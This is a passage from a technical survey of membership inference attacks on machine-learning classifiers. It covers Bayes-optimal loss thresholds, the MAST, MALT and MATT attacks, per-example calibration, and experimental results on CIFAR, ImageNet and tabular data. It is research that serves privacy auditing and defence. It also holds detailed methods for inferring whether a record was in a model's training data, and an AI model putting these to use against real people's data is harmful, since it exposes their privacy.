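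Errors seldom cost the same. Let C_FP be the cost of calling a non-member a member and C_FN the cost of missing a member, and let p be the membership probability. Answering "member" costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and answering "non-member" costs p × C_FN. The first is cheaper when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed C_FP/C_FN, so the attacker should answer "member" if

ℓ(θ, z) < τ(z) + T × ( ln(λ/(1 − λ)) − ln(C_FP/C_FN) )

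Treating a false accusation as nine times as bad as a missed member moves the threshold by the same amount as lowering the prior from 0.5 to 0.1. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, answering "member" at a loss of 0.05 is justified only if a false accusation is at most about twice as bad as a miss.

An attacker may prefer to cap the false-positive rate instead of weighting the two kinds of error. Carlini and colleagues take this approach and apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the most powerful test at a given false-positive rate compares the likelihood ratio of the two hypotheses with a cut-off. When R is fixed, the score s is the logarithm of that ratio, so a cap on false positives changes the attacker's loss threshold but not the form of the rule.

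### The limit on easy records

The cross-entropy loss cannot fall below zero, so the score cannot exceed τ(z)/T. This limits how confident the attacker can be that a record is a member, and the limit is low for easy records. At T = 1, the limit depends only on the average probability that the OUT models give to the correct label. The table shows the highest membership probability that any target model could produce.

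| Average OUT probability of the correct label | τ | Highest membership probability, λ = 0.5 | Highest membership probability, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.101 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 0.473 (worked example) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

A sharp, typical photograph that almost every model classifies correctly with probability 0.99 belongs in the first row. Even if the target model gives the correct label probability 1, the attacker's estimate barely moves from the prior. Training on such a picture could hardly change the model's prediction, so the attacker learns little from it about whether the picture was in the training set. The records a low loss can expose are those that models get wrong unless they have trained on them. The pictures most exposed in Khalil and colleagues' experiments, such as the cat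 behind a red net, fit this description.

No such ceiling applies when the attacker infers that a picture was not in the training set. The attacker can be almost certain of this if the target has a very high loss on the picture but every OUT model has a low loss on it.

Which records count as easy depends on the temperature, because the limit is τ/T. With τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the highest membership probability is 0.52 for T = 1 but 0.73 for T = 0.1. A procedure that nearly always finds the lowest possible training loss has a low temperature, so it can expose records that would be safe at a higher one.

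The limit also helps explain why a global threshold works at all. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) starts from the same exponential distribution but avoids calculating τ. Because losses are never negative, the average of exp(−loss/T) over OUT models is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at least exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T). Using this lower bound in place of the ratio gives a rule with one threshold for every record. This is equivalent to setting τ to zero, which is accurate for easy records and increasingly wrong for harder ones. The paper therefore offers the result as an explanation of why loss thresholds perform well, not as a proof that they are optimal.

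### Averaging over the other records

τ depends on R, because R determines which models count as typical. An attacker rarely knows R, so both theorems average over it. The average must weight each R by its probability given the observed model, or the step that introduced it is invalid. Sablayrolles and colleagues write it as an average over R and compare it with training shadow models, which might wrongly suggest picking the other members at random, without regard to the target.

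*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* assumes that the attacker already knows all the records in the pool. The attacker is uncertain only about which records other than the target were used for training, so the attack averages over those memberships, given the target model.

The coin flips that determine membership are independent, but Du, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* that the memberships of two records become dependent once the attacker sees the model's outputs. Both records could have helped produce those outputs, so evidence that one was a member changes how much the other is needed to explain them.

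In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants to know whether a photograph of a rare bird was in the training set, and the pool contains a second photograph of the same bird that is harder to classify. Models trained on the second photograph have low loss on the first even when the first was not in their training set, so τ is 0.1 if the second is a member and 3 if it is not. The target model's loss on the first photograph is 0.05, with T = 1 and λ = 0.5. The membership probability of the first photograph is then σ(0.05), or 0.51, if the second is a member, and σ(2.95), or 0.95, if it is not.

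Averaging these with the prior weights of one half each gives 0.73. But suppose the target does so well on the second photograph that this photograph was a member with probability 0.95. The correct average is then 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.53. The second photograph's likely membership already explains the low loss on the first, so almost no evidence remains that the first was a member.

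The effect also appears in experiments. Du and colleagues built an attack that first identifies the most obvious members, then trains new shadow models on the assumption that those records are members. On MNIST, at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it found more than five times as many members as the attack by Carlini and colleagues, which treats each record separately.

### Why the parameters add nothing beyond the loss

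The derivation assumes the attacker has all of the target model's parameters, but with R fixed, the final formula uses them only to compute ℓ(θ, z). Everything else about the parameters is in q(θ), which appears in the densities for both members and non-members and cancels from their ratio. Two target models with different parameters but the same loss on z therefore give the same score. The attacker still needs τ(z), but that depends on models trained without z, not on the target's parameters.

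The average over R needs a separate argument, because its weights depend on θ. Applying Bayes' formula to all the memberships in a known pool at once gives

P(m_1, …, m_n | θ) ∝ P(m_1, …, m_n) × exp(−(1/T) × Σ m_i ℓ(θ, z_i)) / Z

Z normalizes the distribution of parameters for those memberships. It is an integral over all possible parameters, so it does not depend on the target model's parameters. The target model therefore enters the formula only through its n losses on the records in the pool, which an attacker can obtain with n black-box queries. These losses are a sufficient statistic for the memberships, meaning that once the attacker has them, the parameters contain no further information about which records were in the training set.

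The full optimal attack may thus use the target's losses on other records as well as on z, but it never uses the parameters directly. If R is fixed, it also doesn't use the probabilities of the wrong classes for z, though Shokri and colleagues' attack model took these as inputs.

Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that an optimal black-box attack is as good as any white-box one. They suggested that this might explain why they knew of no white-box attack that had beaten the best black-box ones. The result had a lasting influence on which attacks researchers studied. In 2026, Jebreel and colleagues still cited the near-equivalence of black-box and white-box access as a reason to concentrate on black-box attacks. The optimal attack is hard to carry out because nobody can compute τ exactly for a neural network, so Sablayrolles and colleagues proposed approximations.

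The cancellation also depends entirely on the exponential distribution. If membership changes the distribution of parameters in a way the loss does not capture, some of the parameters' information remains in the ratio. Suri, Zhang and Evans argue in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) that this happens with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Their objection does not invalidate Theorem 1, which is the starting point for their own derivation.

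## 2019: three computable approximations and how well they worked

To apply the exact rule, an attacker would need τ(z) for every possible set of other members. In a pool of 100 records, each record has 2^99 such sets, or about 6 × 10^29. For each set, τ is an average over every model that training could produce, which for a neural network means an integral over thousands or millions of parameters. The attacker would also need the temperature T, and nobody knows which T describes an ordinary training run.

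Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore derived three attacks that each omit part of the rule. The attacks are MAST (membership attack with a sample threshold), MALT (with a loss threshold) and MATT (with a Taylor threshold).

### One threshold per record, or one for all

MAST uses a separate threshold for each record but ignores how that threshold depends on the other training data. It pools OUT models trained on many different sets, treats them as draws from a single distribution, and applies the theorem's formula for τ to the pool. The score is τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z).

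(Where the paper restates τ for MAST, it omits the minus sign and the factor T. Taken literally, that version would give the hardest records the lowest thresholds. The theorem and the paper's own worked example have the right sign.)

In the example of the two photographs of a rare bird, pooling overestimates the probability that the first was a member. The threshold for the first photograph was 0.1 if the second was a member and 3 if it was not. An equal mixture of both kinds of OUT model gives a threshold of 0.74, so a target loss of 0.05 yields a membership probability of 0.67. The full rule gave 0.53 because it took into account that the second photograph was very probably a member.

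MALT simplifies the rule further by replacing τ(z) with one constant. The attacker answers "member" if ℓ(θ, z) < τ, which is the loss-threshold attack. The theory thus gives a reason for using a global threshold, and implies that it works nearly as well as per-record thresholds if records are about equally hard for models that did not train on them.

Yeom and colleagues set their attack's threshold at the average training loss, while Sablayrolles and colleagues estimated MALT's threshold from data whose membership the attacker knows. They also argued that the attack model of Shokri and colleagues performs essentially the same estimation, but less reliably, because it has to learn the logarithm from raw probabilities.

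### MATT: a Taylor expansion in the parameters

MATT returns to the ratio of parameter densities in Theorem 1 and assumes that both densities are normal. Without z in the training set, the density is centred on θ₀, the parameters with the lowest total loss on the other members. With z, it is centred on θ₁, the minimum after adding z. Both have the same inverse covariance matrix H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, on the assumption that one record barely changes it. The logarithm of the ratio is then

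½(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀) − ½(θ − θ₁)ᵀH(θ − θ₁)

With δ = θ₁ − θ₀, this simplifies to

(θ − θ₀)ᵀHδ − ½δᵀHδ

The attacker can estimate δ without retraining. At θ₀ the gradient of the total loss is zero. Adding z contributes the gradient g of the loss on z at θ₀, and a Taylor expansion shows that the minimum moves by approximately δ = −H⁻¹g. Substituting this gives

−(θ − θ₀)ᵀg − ½gᵀH⁻¹g

As the number of records n grows, the first term shrinks like 1/√n and the second like 1/n. MATT drops the second and keeps

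score = −(θ − θ₀)ᵀg

The score is positive if the target's parameters differ from θ₀ in the direction a training step on z would have moved them. The matrix H cancels, so the attacker doesn't need to compute it.

To first order, this score equals ℓ(θ₀, z) − ℓ(θ, z), which is how much lower the target's loss on z is than that of one model trained without z. MATT is therefore close to a loss attack with a per-example threshold. MALT lacks that threshold, so MATT can beat it without contradicting the claim that the loss contains everything the attacker needs.

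The attack requires white-box access and a training problem with one clear minimum. Neural networks have many minima, and reordering a network's internal channels changes its parameters but not its predictions, so subtracting one network's parameters from another's is meaningless.

### A worked example with Gaussian data

The value of a per-example threshold is easiest to see in a problem where someone can calculate everything. Each record z is a list of d = 2,000 independent numbers, normally distributed with variance one around a population mean μ. The pool holds 100 records, of which k = 50 are members. The "model" θ is simply the average of the members, and the loss is half the squared distance between record and model, ½‖z − θ‖². Setting μ to zero loses nothing, and multiplying out the square gives

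loss = ½‖z‖² − z·θ + ½‖θ‖²

The first term measures how unusual the record is. It averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of √(d/2), or about 32, for members and non-members alike. The last term is about 20 for every record. Only the middle term depends on membership. For a non-member, z·θ averages zero with a variance of about d/k = 40, so its standard deviation is 6.3. A member's own values make up one fiftieth of θ, which adds ‖z‖²/50, or about 40, to z·θ.

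The average loss is therefore 1,000 − 40 + 20 = 980 for members and 1,020 for non-members. The difference of 40 is only about 1.3 standard deviations because ‖z‖² varies so much.

For the per-example threshold, the OUT models are normally distributed around zero with variance 1/k in each coordinate. At T = 1 the integral for τ has an exact solution:

τ(z) = ‖z‖² × k / (2(k + 1)) + (d/2) × ln(1 + 1/k)

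Subtracting the loss from τ(z) removes 50/51 of the first term. The rest averages 19.6 and varies by only 0.6 between records, so almost all the remaining variation comes from z·θ.

| | Members' average | Non-members' average | Standard deviation | Separation in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, global threshold | 980 | 1,020 | about 32 | 1.3 |
| τ(z) − loss, per-example threshold | +20 | −20 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

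A cut-off halfway between the averages classifies about 74% of records correctly in the first case and 99.9% in the second. (Sablayrolles and colleagues leave out the logarithmic term of τ in their main formula. It is the same for every record and does not affect the separation, but it is needed to put the halfway point at zero.)

In general, the separation is √(2d)/k with a global threshold and √(d/k) with a per-example one, so the benefit of calibration grows with the size of the training set. With 500 members instead of 50, a global threshold would separate the groups by 0.13 standard deviations and a per-example threshold by 2.

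Other work on averages supports the calculation. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, show that what an exact average leaks about a record depends on the record's squared distance from μ divided by the number of records. That ratio is 2,000/50, again 40, for a typical record here and 160 for one twice as far from μ. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, subtract μ from both z and θ and use z·θ as the score. They show that this attack also works against less accurate averages, however the publisher produced the error. Raising the typical error per coordinate in this example from 0.14 to 0.3 would still leave the groups about 3 standard deviations apart.

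The attacker must know or estimate μ. Using the average of m other records instead of μ reduces the separation to 40/√(40 + 2,000/m), which is 4.5 for m = 50 and 0.9 for m = 1. This agrees with the limits that Haghifam, Smith and Ullman prove in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) for an attacker who knows how the population varies but not its mean. An attacker who doesn't know the covariance either may need many more reference records than the training set contains if the published average is noisy. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that attacks which use reference data only to set a threshold, as MAST does, can understate the leakage in such cases.

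### Fitting the thresholds

For real classifiers, Sablayrolles and colleagues fitted the thresholds instead of calculating τ from a temperature. For MALT, they simulated training sets so they knew which records were members, then chose the loss threshold that best separated members from non-members. Choosing the threshold on the same records they then attacked made almost no difference, because a single number leaves little room for overfitting.

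MAST set a threshold for every image using 30 shadow models. Each model was trained on 15,000 images from a pool of 30,000, which gave about 15 IN models and 15 OUT models per image. The threshold for an image was the loss that best separated its IN losses from its OUT losses. Carlini and colleagues describe this threshold as close to the midpoint between the average IN and OUT losses.

The theorem defines τ using OUT models alone, so a midpoint may look like a different rule. But suppose the OUT losses on z are normally distributed with mean a and variance v. The formula for τ then gives

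τ(z) = a − v/(2T)

Adding z to the training set reweights the OUT models by exp(−loss/T), which moves the average loss from a to a − v/T. So τ lies halfway between the OUT average and the IN average, and an attacker can use the midpoint without knowing T. The midpoint can be a good approximation even when the losses are not normal. In the earlier example with OUT losses of 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 2.0, the reweighted average at T = 1 is 0.58 and the midpoint is 0.77, close to the exact τ of 0.75.

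### Logistic regression

The first experiment used logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss has a single minimum, so that MATT could be included. The classifier distinguished trucks from boats in CIFAR-10, using features from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100. Half of each pool of n images were members, and another n/2 images were used to train θ₀ for MATT. The table gives accuracy at the best threshold, averaged over 100 runs. The 0-1 rule, which labels every correctly classified image a member, is the same as the gap attack.

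| Pool size n | 0-1 rule | MALT | MATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 52.1% | 54.4% | 57.0% |
| 1,000 | 51.4% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| 2,000 | 50.8% | 51.7% | 53.0% |
| 4,000 | 51.0% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| 6,000 | 50.7% | 51.0% | 51.8% |

MATT does best in every row, followed by MALT and then the 0-1 rule, but all three attacks are weak, and with 6,000 images they are barely better than guessing. At n = 400, the membership advantage is 0.14 for MATT, 0.09 for MALT and 0.04 for the 0-1 rule. To get MATT's improvement, the attacker needs white-box access and a second dataset.

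MALT was also better at finding non-members than members. With n = 400, its average precision was 55.8% for non-members and 51.9% for members. Average precision is the precision averaged over a ranking of all the images, and a random order scores about 50%. Easy images account for the difference, since their loss is low whether or not the model trained on them. MATT scored 60.1% for non-members and 57.1% for members.

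### A small network on CIFAR-10

The second experiment attacked a network with two convolutional and two linear layers, the design that Shokri and colleagues had used, trained on 15,000 images. The paper reports these accuracies:

| Attack | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0-1 rule | 69.4% |
| Shadow models | 73.9% |
| MALT | 77.1% |
| MAST | 77.6% |

Sablayrolles and colleagues took the first two figures from the earlier papers, and neither appears to be an accuracy. The 69.4% equals the precision that Yeom and colleagues reported for their average-loss threshold, which isn't the 0-1 rule. With a recall of almost 1, that precision corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 78%. The 73.9% falls within the range of precisions that Shokri and colleagues reported, and would correspond to an accuracy of 81% or 82%. The earlier attacks also targeted different networks, so the table cannot support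 the paper's claim that MALT outperforms shadow models.

Carlini and colleagues later made a fairer comparison by running both kinds of attack on the same, better-generalizing networks. A global loss threshold, which needs no trained attack model, nearly matched the shadow-model attack on CIFAR-10, with a balanced accuracy of 59.4% against 59.6%, and beat it on CIFAR-100, with 78.0% against 74.5%.

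The comparison between MALT and MAST is sounder because both attacked the same network. MAST's gain of half a percentage point is surprisingly small given the Gaussian example. Part of that gain may come from the set-up, because MAST fitted its thresholds to the images it attacked, while MALT fitted its threshold to other images.

Sablayrolles and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the training images vary so much that τ(z) is hard to estimate well. The other is that the estimated thresholds clustered so tightly around one value that using them instead of a constant changed little. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, differences in difficulty caused nearly all the variation in the loss, so calibration could remove a great deal of it.

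Even with 256 shadow models, Carlini and colleagues found that MAST had lower balanced accuracy than the global threshold, at 56.3% against 59.4% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% against 78.0% on CIFAR-100. Poor estimates from too few shadow models therefore cannot fully explain MAST's lower accuracy. They point out that the attack uses only the averages of the IN and OUT losses, although the spread of the losses differs greatly between images and cross-entropy losses are far from normally distributed.

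A midpoint can then be a bad threshold. Suppose nine of ten OUT models have a loss of 0.1 on a picture and the tenth has a loss of 5, while every IN model has a loss of 0.01. The OUT average is 0.59 and the midpoint is 0.30, so the attack would wrongly classify the picture as a member for nine of the ten OUT models. A global threshold of 0.05 would classify the picture correctly for every model.

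Accuracy also hides the main benefit of per-example thresholds, which later tests found at very low false-positive rates.

### ImageNet and data augmentation

Because MAST had added so little, Sablayrolles and colleagues used only MALT and the 0-1 rule in their largest experiment. They split ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, in half and trained two standard networks, ResNet-101 and VGG-16, on one half. They also varied the data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each picture. The alterations were mirror images and crops, and the crops were either limited to shifts of five pixels or unrestricted.

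| Network | Augmentation | 0-1 rule | MALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | None | 76.3% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-101 | Flips, small crops | 69.5% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-101 | Flips, full crops | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| VGG-16 | None | 77.4% | 90.8% |
| VGG-16 | Flips, small crops | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 | Flips, full crops | 63.8% | 64.3% |

Without augmentation, each picture's loss was enough to guess membership correctly nine times out of ten, even with over half a million training pictures. These networks overfitted severely. The 0-1 figure for ResNet-101 implies a gap of about 53 percentage points between training and test accuracy.

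The strongest augmentation reduced that gap to about 31 points. It reduced the benefit of knowing the exact loss, rather than only whether the network classified the image correctly, even more. MALT's lead over the 0-1 rule fell from 14.1 points to 2.6 for ResNet-101 and from 13.4 to 0.5 for VGG-16.

Part of this apparent protection comes from the attack, which measured the loss on only one version of each picture. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) repeats the Bayesian derivation for a model trained on altered copies of each picture. The total training loss then includes the losses on all of a member's copies, so the optimal score depends on how their sum compares with a threshold. In practice, the attacker alters the picture in the same ways, queries the target with every copy and averages the losses. On CIFAR-10, these averages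 overlapped much less between members and non-members than single losses did. Against a network with a test accuracy above 95%, the paper's attacks guessed membership correctly 70.1% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier attack.

Augmentation still protects the training data to some extent. In CIFAR-100 tests reported in *Membership-Doctor* (2022), an attack that uses a model's three highest probabilities was 97.5% accurate against a network trained without augmentation. Against augmented networks, its accuracy was 89.3% with simple alterations and 71.0% with random ones, even when the attacker also queried altered copies.

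## 2019 to 2021: calibrating the threshold to the model, the class and the example

Suppose a target model has a loss of 0.02 on a sharp photograph of a truck, which was not in its training set, and a loss of 0.60 on a photograph of a half-hidden cat, which was in its training set. Models that trained on neither picture typically have a loss of 0.03 on the truck and 2.1 on the cat. Any global threshold loose enough to catch the cat also flags the truck, and a threshold between 0.02 and 0.60 gets both pictures wrong. Subtracting the target's loss from this typical OUT loss gives 0.01 for the truck and 1.50 for the cat, so the member now ranks above the non-member. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) likewise argues that a single threshold confuses easy non-members with members, and that the evidence is how the loss compares with what is normal for that example.

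In 2019, MAST's thresholds for individual images barely improved on a single threshold. Over the next two years, researchers tried other ways of setting the threshold and began to judge attacks by more than accuracy.

### A threshold for a chosen false-positive rate

An attacker who uses the average training loss as the threshold cannot control how many non-members they wrongly label as members. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker set a maximum false-positive rate α, then find a threshold that keeps the rate within that limit.

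1. The attacker draws a training set from the same population, as large as the target's, and trains a model in the same way.
2. The attacker computes this model's loss on its members and on fresh records, mixed in the proportion they expect among the records they will test.
3. Among the thresholds with an FPR of at most α, the attacker picks the one with the highest TPR and applies it to the target.

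The attacker can also vary α to look for the highest precision or advantage. The table shows the results for a network trained on 10,000 shopping records. The network classified all of its training records correctly and 71% of new ones.

| Threshold | Value | Membership advantage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.00010 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Chosen for precision | 0.00037 | 0.60 | 73% |
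| Chosen for advantage | 0.00060 | 0.62 | 73% |

The average training loss was too tight here, whereas it had been too loose in Yeom and colleagues' tests on images.

No threshold could bring the FPR down to 1% on this network. About 959 of the 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, so even the tightest threshold flagged almost 10% of non-members. On a set of news articles, the tightest threshold flagged about a third of non-members, and the best precision was 58%.

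Jayaraman and colleagues proposed an attack called Morgan, which also sets a lower limit on the loss to exclude the records that are easiest for the model. It then adds slight random noise to each remaining record 100 times and requires the loss to rise nearly every time, as it would if training had left the record near a local minimum of the loss. On the shopping data, Morgan's precision was 98%, but it found only about one member in a thousand. With ten non-members for every member, its precision was still 97.5%, while the best precision of the plain loss threshold fell from 73% to 21%.

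A threshold chosen on one model is useful only if it works on another. Many papers avoid this issue by trying every threshold on the target and reporting the whole ROC curve. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* points out that a real attacker must choose one threshold in advance. The evidence that this works is fairly encouraging at moderate false-positive rates (FPRs). In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, the attacker averages the thresholds that give a 1% FPR on ten simulated targets, and this average gives an FPR close to 1% on real targets. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) takes the median threshold over many shadow models and finds that it becomes unstable when the attacker aims for a very low FPR.

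### A threshold for each class

Some classes are harder to classify than others, so a loss that is normal for non-members of one class can suggest membership in the training set for another. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, train one shadow model and choose, for each class, the threshold that best separates members from non-members. Shokri and colleagues had trained a separate attack model for each class for a similar reason. Against a classifier of Texas hospital records, class-specific thresholds raised the accuracy of the loss attack from 64.7% to 67.8%.

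The gain in precision can be much larger. When Jayaraman and colleagues combined class thresholds with their own selection procedure, the best precision rose from 76% to 92% on the hospital records and from 58% to 93% on the news articles. The advantage at those thresholds was only 0.10 and 0.01, respectively, so the attack labeled few records as members. On the shopping data, precision hardly changed. Class thresholds need enough records in every class, and one of Song and Mittal's datasets had only about 33 per class.

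Song and Mittal also proposed a new score. Some researchers had considered using the entropy of the output, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is low when the model is confident. But entropy ignores the correct label, so a model that is certain and wrong gets the same score as one that is certain and right. Their modified entropy corrects this:

modified entropy = −(1 − p_y) ln p_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i ln(1 − p_i)

The modified entropy decreases as the probability of the correct label increases, and increases with the probability of any wrong label. For the earlier picture, with probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, the ordinary entropy is 0.81 whatever the picture shows. The modified entropy is 0.17 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.93 if it shows a dog.

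With class thresholds on the hospital records, modified entropy was 67.7% accurate and ordinary entropy 60.2%. The loss alone was 67.8% accurate. Modified entropy did better than the loss on a small set of location records, by 78.1% to 76.3%, but the two were nearly equal in most tests. The Bayes-optimal rule roughly predicts this, since it doesn't use the wrong classes' probabilities when the other members are fixed.

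These simple scores undermined a published defence, MemGuard, which adds noise to a model's output probabilities without changing the predicted label. Its developers reported that attacks on a hospital model were only 50.3% accurate. Song and Mittal applied the gap attack to the same model and achieved 74.2% accuracy. The noise could not affect this attack, because it depends only on whether the predicted label is correct.

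They also turned the score into a probability of membership. For each record, they compared how common its modified entropy was among the shadow model's members and non-members of the same class, then applied Bayes' rule. On the shopping data, these probabilities were typically within 5 to 9 percentage points of the true share of members, while the outputs of a neural-network attack were off by about 25 points. But on the undefended hospital model, only 85% of the records with an estimated probability of 1 were members. The method does not account for differences in difficulty between examples of the same class.

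### Subtracting the typical loss

Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, calibrate to the individual example by the subtraction used for the truck and the cat:

calibrated score = average loss of OUT models on z − target's loss on z

The attacker calls z a member if the score exceeds a constant, and the best constant was often barely above zero. Long and colleagues had used a similar comparison in 2018 to pick out a few exposed records. Watson and colleagues applied it to every record and usually trained just one OUT model. The table gives some of their results.

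| Dataset | AUC, loss | AUC, calibrated | Accuracy, loss | Accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.542 | 0.648 | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 71.2% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.603 | 0.690 | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.903 | 91.1% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.557 | 54.2% | 54.5% |

The abstract's claim of fewer false positives "without a loss in accuracy" is not true of the two unaugmented CIFAR models. Training ten OUT models instead of one did not restore the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

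Without calibration, the loss attack on CIFAR-10 has an AUC of 0.676 and a balanced accuracy of 0.712. If a lower loss were always stronger evidence of membership, the AUC would be at least as high as the balanced accuracy, so over some range of losses a lower loss must be weaker evidence. This would happen if many easy non-members had the lowest losses. Consistent with this, Watson and colleagues found that the uncalibrated attack was no better than guessing at low false-positive rates.

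They explain the drop in accuracy with a calibrated version of the gap attack, which calls an example a member only if the target classifies it correctly and the OUT model does not. If the two models agreed on every non-member, there would be no false positives. In practice, separately trained models disagree by chance. Let ε₂ be the share of non-members that only the target gets right, and ε₁ the share of members that only the OUT model gets right. Then

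accuracy = ½ + ½ × (training accuracy − test accuracy) + ½ × (ε₁ − ε₂)

On the CIFAR models, ε₁ was at most about 2% and ε₂ was 8% to 12%, which lowers the attack's accuracy by 3 to 6 points. But its FPR is only ε₂, whereas the ordinary gap attack's FPR equals the target's test accuracy, so the loss of accuracy is worthwhile for an attacker who wants to avoid false accusations.

Subtracting the average OUT loss also only approximates the Bayes-optimal rule, which uses τ(z) instead of that average. In the earlier example with four OUT models, the average was 0.95 and τ was 0.75, so a target loss of 0.85 counts as evidence for membership under Watson and colleagues' score but against it under the exact rule. The error grows with the spread of the OUT losses. It may partly explain why, as *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) reports, calibration greatly raises the scores of some non-members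 with medium or high losses, so that they overlap with members.

Calibration can also discard useful information. Suppose an easy member has a loss of 0.001 where 0.03 is typical, and a hard non-member has a loss of 2.0 where 2.1 is typical. The calibrated scores are 0.029 and 0.10, so the non-member looks more like a member, although the raw losses rank the two correctly. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) therefore trains a classifier on both the raw and the calibrated score, together with the label and information about neighbouring records.

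An attacker with white-box access can avoid training an OUT model from scratch by copying the target and continuing to train the copy on other data until it has partly forgotten the original examples. The attacker then uses the copy as the reference model. On CIFAR-10, Watson and colleagues found that this gave an AUC of 0.708, between those of the plain and fully calibrated attacks.

### One hypothesis test, four thresholds

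*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* brings these methods into a single framework. The attacker observes a model θ and a record z and tests the null hypothesis that z is a fresh draw from the population against the alternative that z came from the training set. The likelihoods of the two hypotheses are

L(non-member) = π(z) × E[p(θ | D)]

L(member) = π(z) × E[p(θ | D′ and z)]

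where π(z) is the probability of drawing z from the population, D is a random training set of n records and D′ one of n − 1. The factor π(z) cancels from the ratio.

The paper's lemma then applies the lower bound described earlier, which relies on the exponential distribution of parameters and on losses that are never negative. It also assumes that n is so large that the average of p(θ | D) hardly depends on whether the training set has n or n − 1 records. This gives, approximately,

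L(member) / L(non-member) ≥ exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T)

Using the bound in place of the ratio gives the loss-threshold attack.

The last step introduces little error for the truck but a large error for the cat. Suppose T = 1 and the OUT losses hardly vary, so that τ is 0.03 for the truck and 2.1 for the cat. With the other members fixed, the true likelihood ratio is exp(0.01) ≈ 1.01 for the truck and exp(1.50) ≈ 4.5 for the cat. The bound gives 0.98 and 0.55. The cat's value is about eight times too low, so evidence for membership looks like evidence against it.

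The paper therefore lets the threshold vary. For a chosen FPR of α, the attacker collects losses typical of non-members and sets the threshold at their α-percentile, so that a fraction α of them fall below it. The four attacks differ in which losses the attacker collects.

- **Attack S** uses the losses of fresh records on shadow models. The threshold is the same for every target and every example, except that the paper computes it separately for each class.
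- **Attack P** uses the losses of fresh records on the target itself, so the threshold depends on the model. It requires no shadow models.
- **Attack R** uses the losses of z on many OUT models, so the threshold depends on the example.
- **Attack D** uses the losses of z on distilled models, which the attacker trains on fresh records labelled with the target's own output probabilities. The threshold depends on both the model and the example.

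Unlike Watson and colleagues' subtraction, Attack R accounts for the spread of the OUT losses as well as their average. Attack R's weakness is that it allows every example the same FPR. For the truck, where training changes almost nothing, it would flag a share α of non-members and hardly more of the members. Very small values of α are also difficult because, with 29 OUT models, the attacker has no observed percentile below about 3% and must interpolate or fit a curve.

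Attack D is meant to account for the rest of the training set, which MAST and Attack R average over without regard to the target. In the example of the two rare-bird photographs, a target that trained on the second photograph would pass some of what it learned to the distilled models. Their loss on the first photograph would then also be low, so Attack D would not count the target's low loss as evidence that the first was a member.

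The main comparison used networks trained on 5,000 shopping records, with 999 shadow, OUT or distilled models for each attack that needed them. The table also includes results on images, including CIFAR-10, for which the paper used only 29 such models. All figures are AUCs.

| Data and training records | S | P | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 5,000 | 0.754 | 0.756 | 0.808 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 0.707 | 0.709 | 0.792 | 0.806 |
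| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.551 | 0.544 |

Most of the improvement came from calibrating the threshold to the example. Calibrating it to the model alone gave almost no improvement, though Attack P matched Attack S without any shadow models. On CIFAR-100, calibration could add little because the networks overfitted so badly that any threshold worked. Attack D's scores on the shopping and CIFAR-10 data are less certain than the others because they come from three target models instead of ten.

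The paper also ran an idealized attack, L, in which the attacker knows every other training record and retrains the model without z. At an FPR of 30% on the shopping data, S found 58% of members, P 59%, R 73%, D 78% and L 97%. Even D, the best practical attack, therefore missed about a fifth of the members that were detectable in principle.

The attacks also differed in which records they found. Of the 5,000 training records, R usually identified about 450 that S and P usually missed. These had relatively high losses, like the cat, and Attack L recognized them more easily than any other group, with an AUC of up to 0.984. S and P found about 125 others that R missed, and Attack L did worse on these than on randomly chosen training records. A developer who used a global threshold to look for the people most at risk would therefore overlook many of them and flag others whose records had little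 effect on the model.

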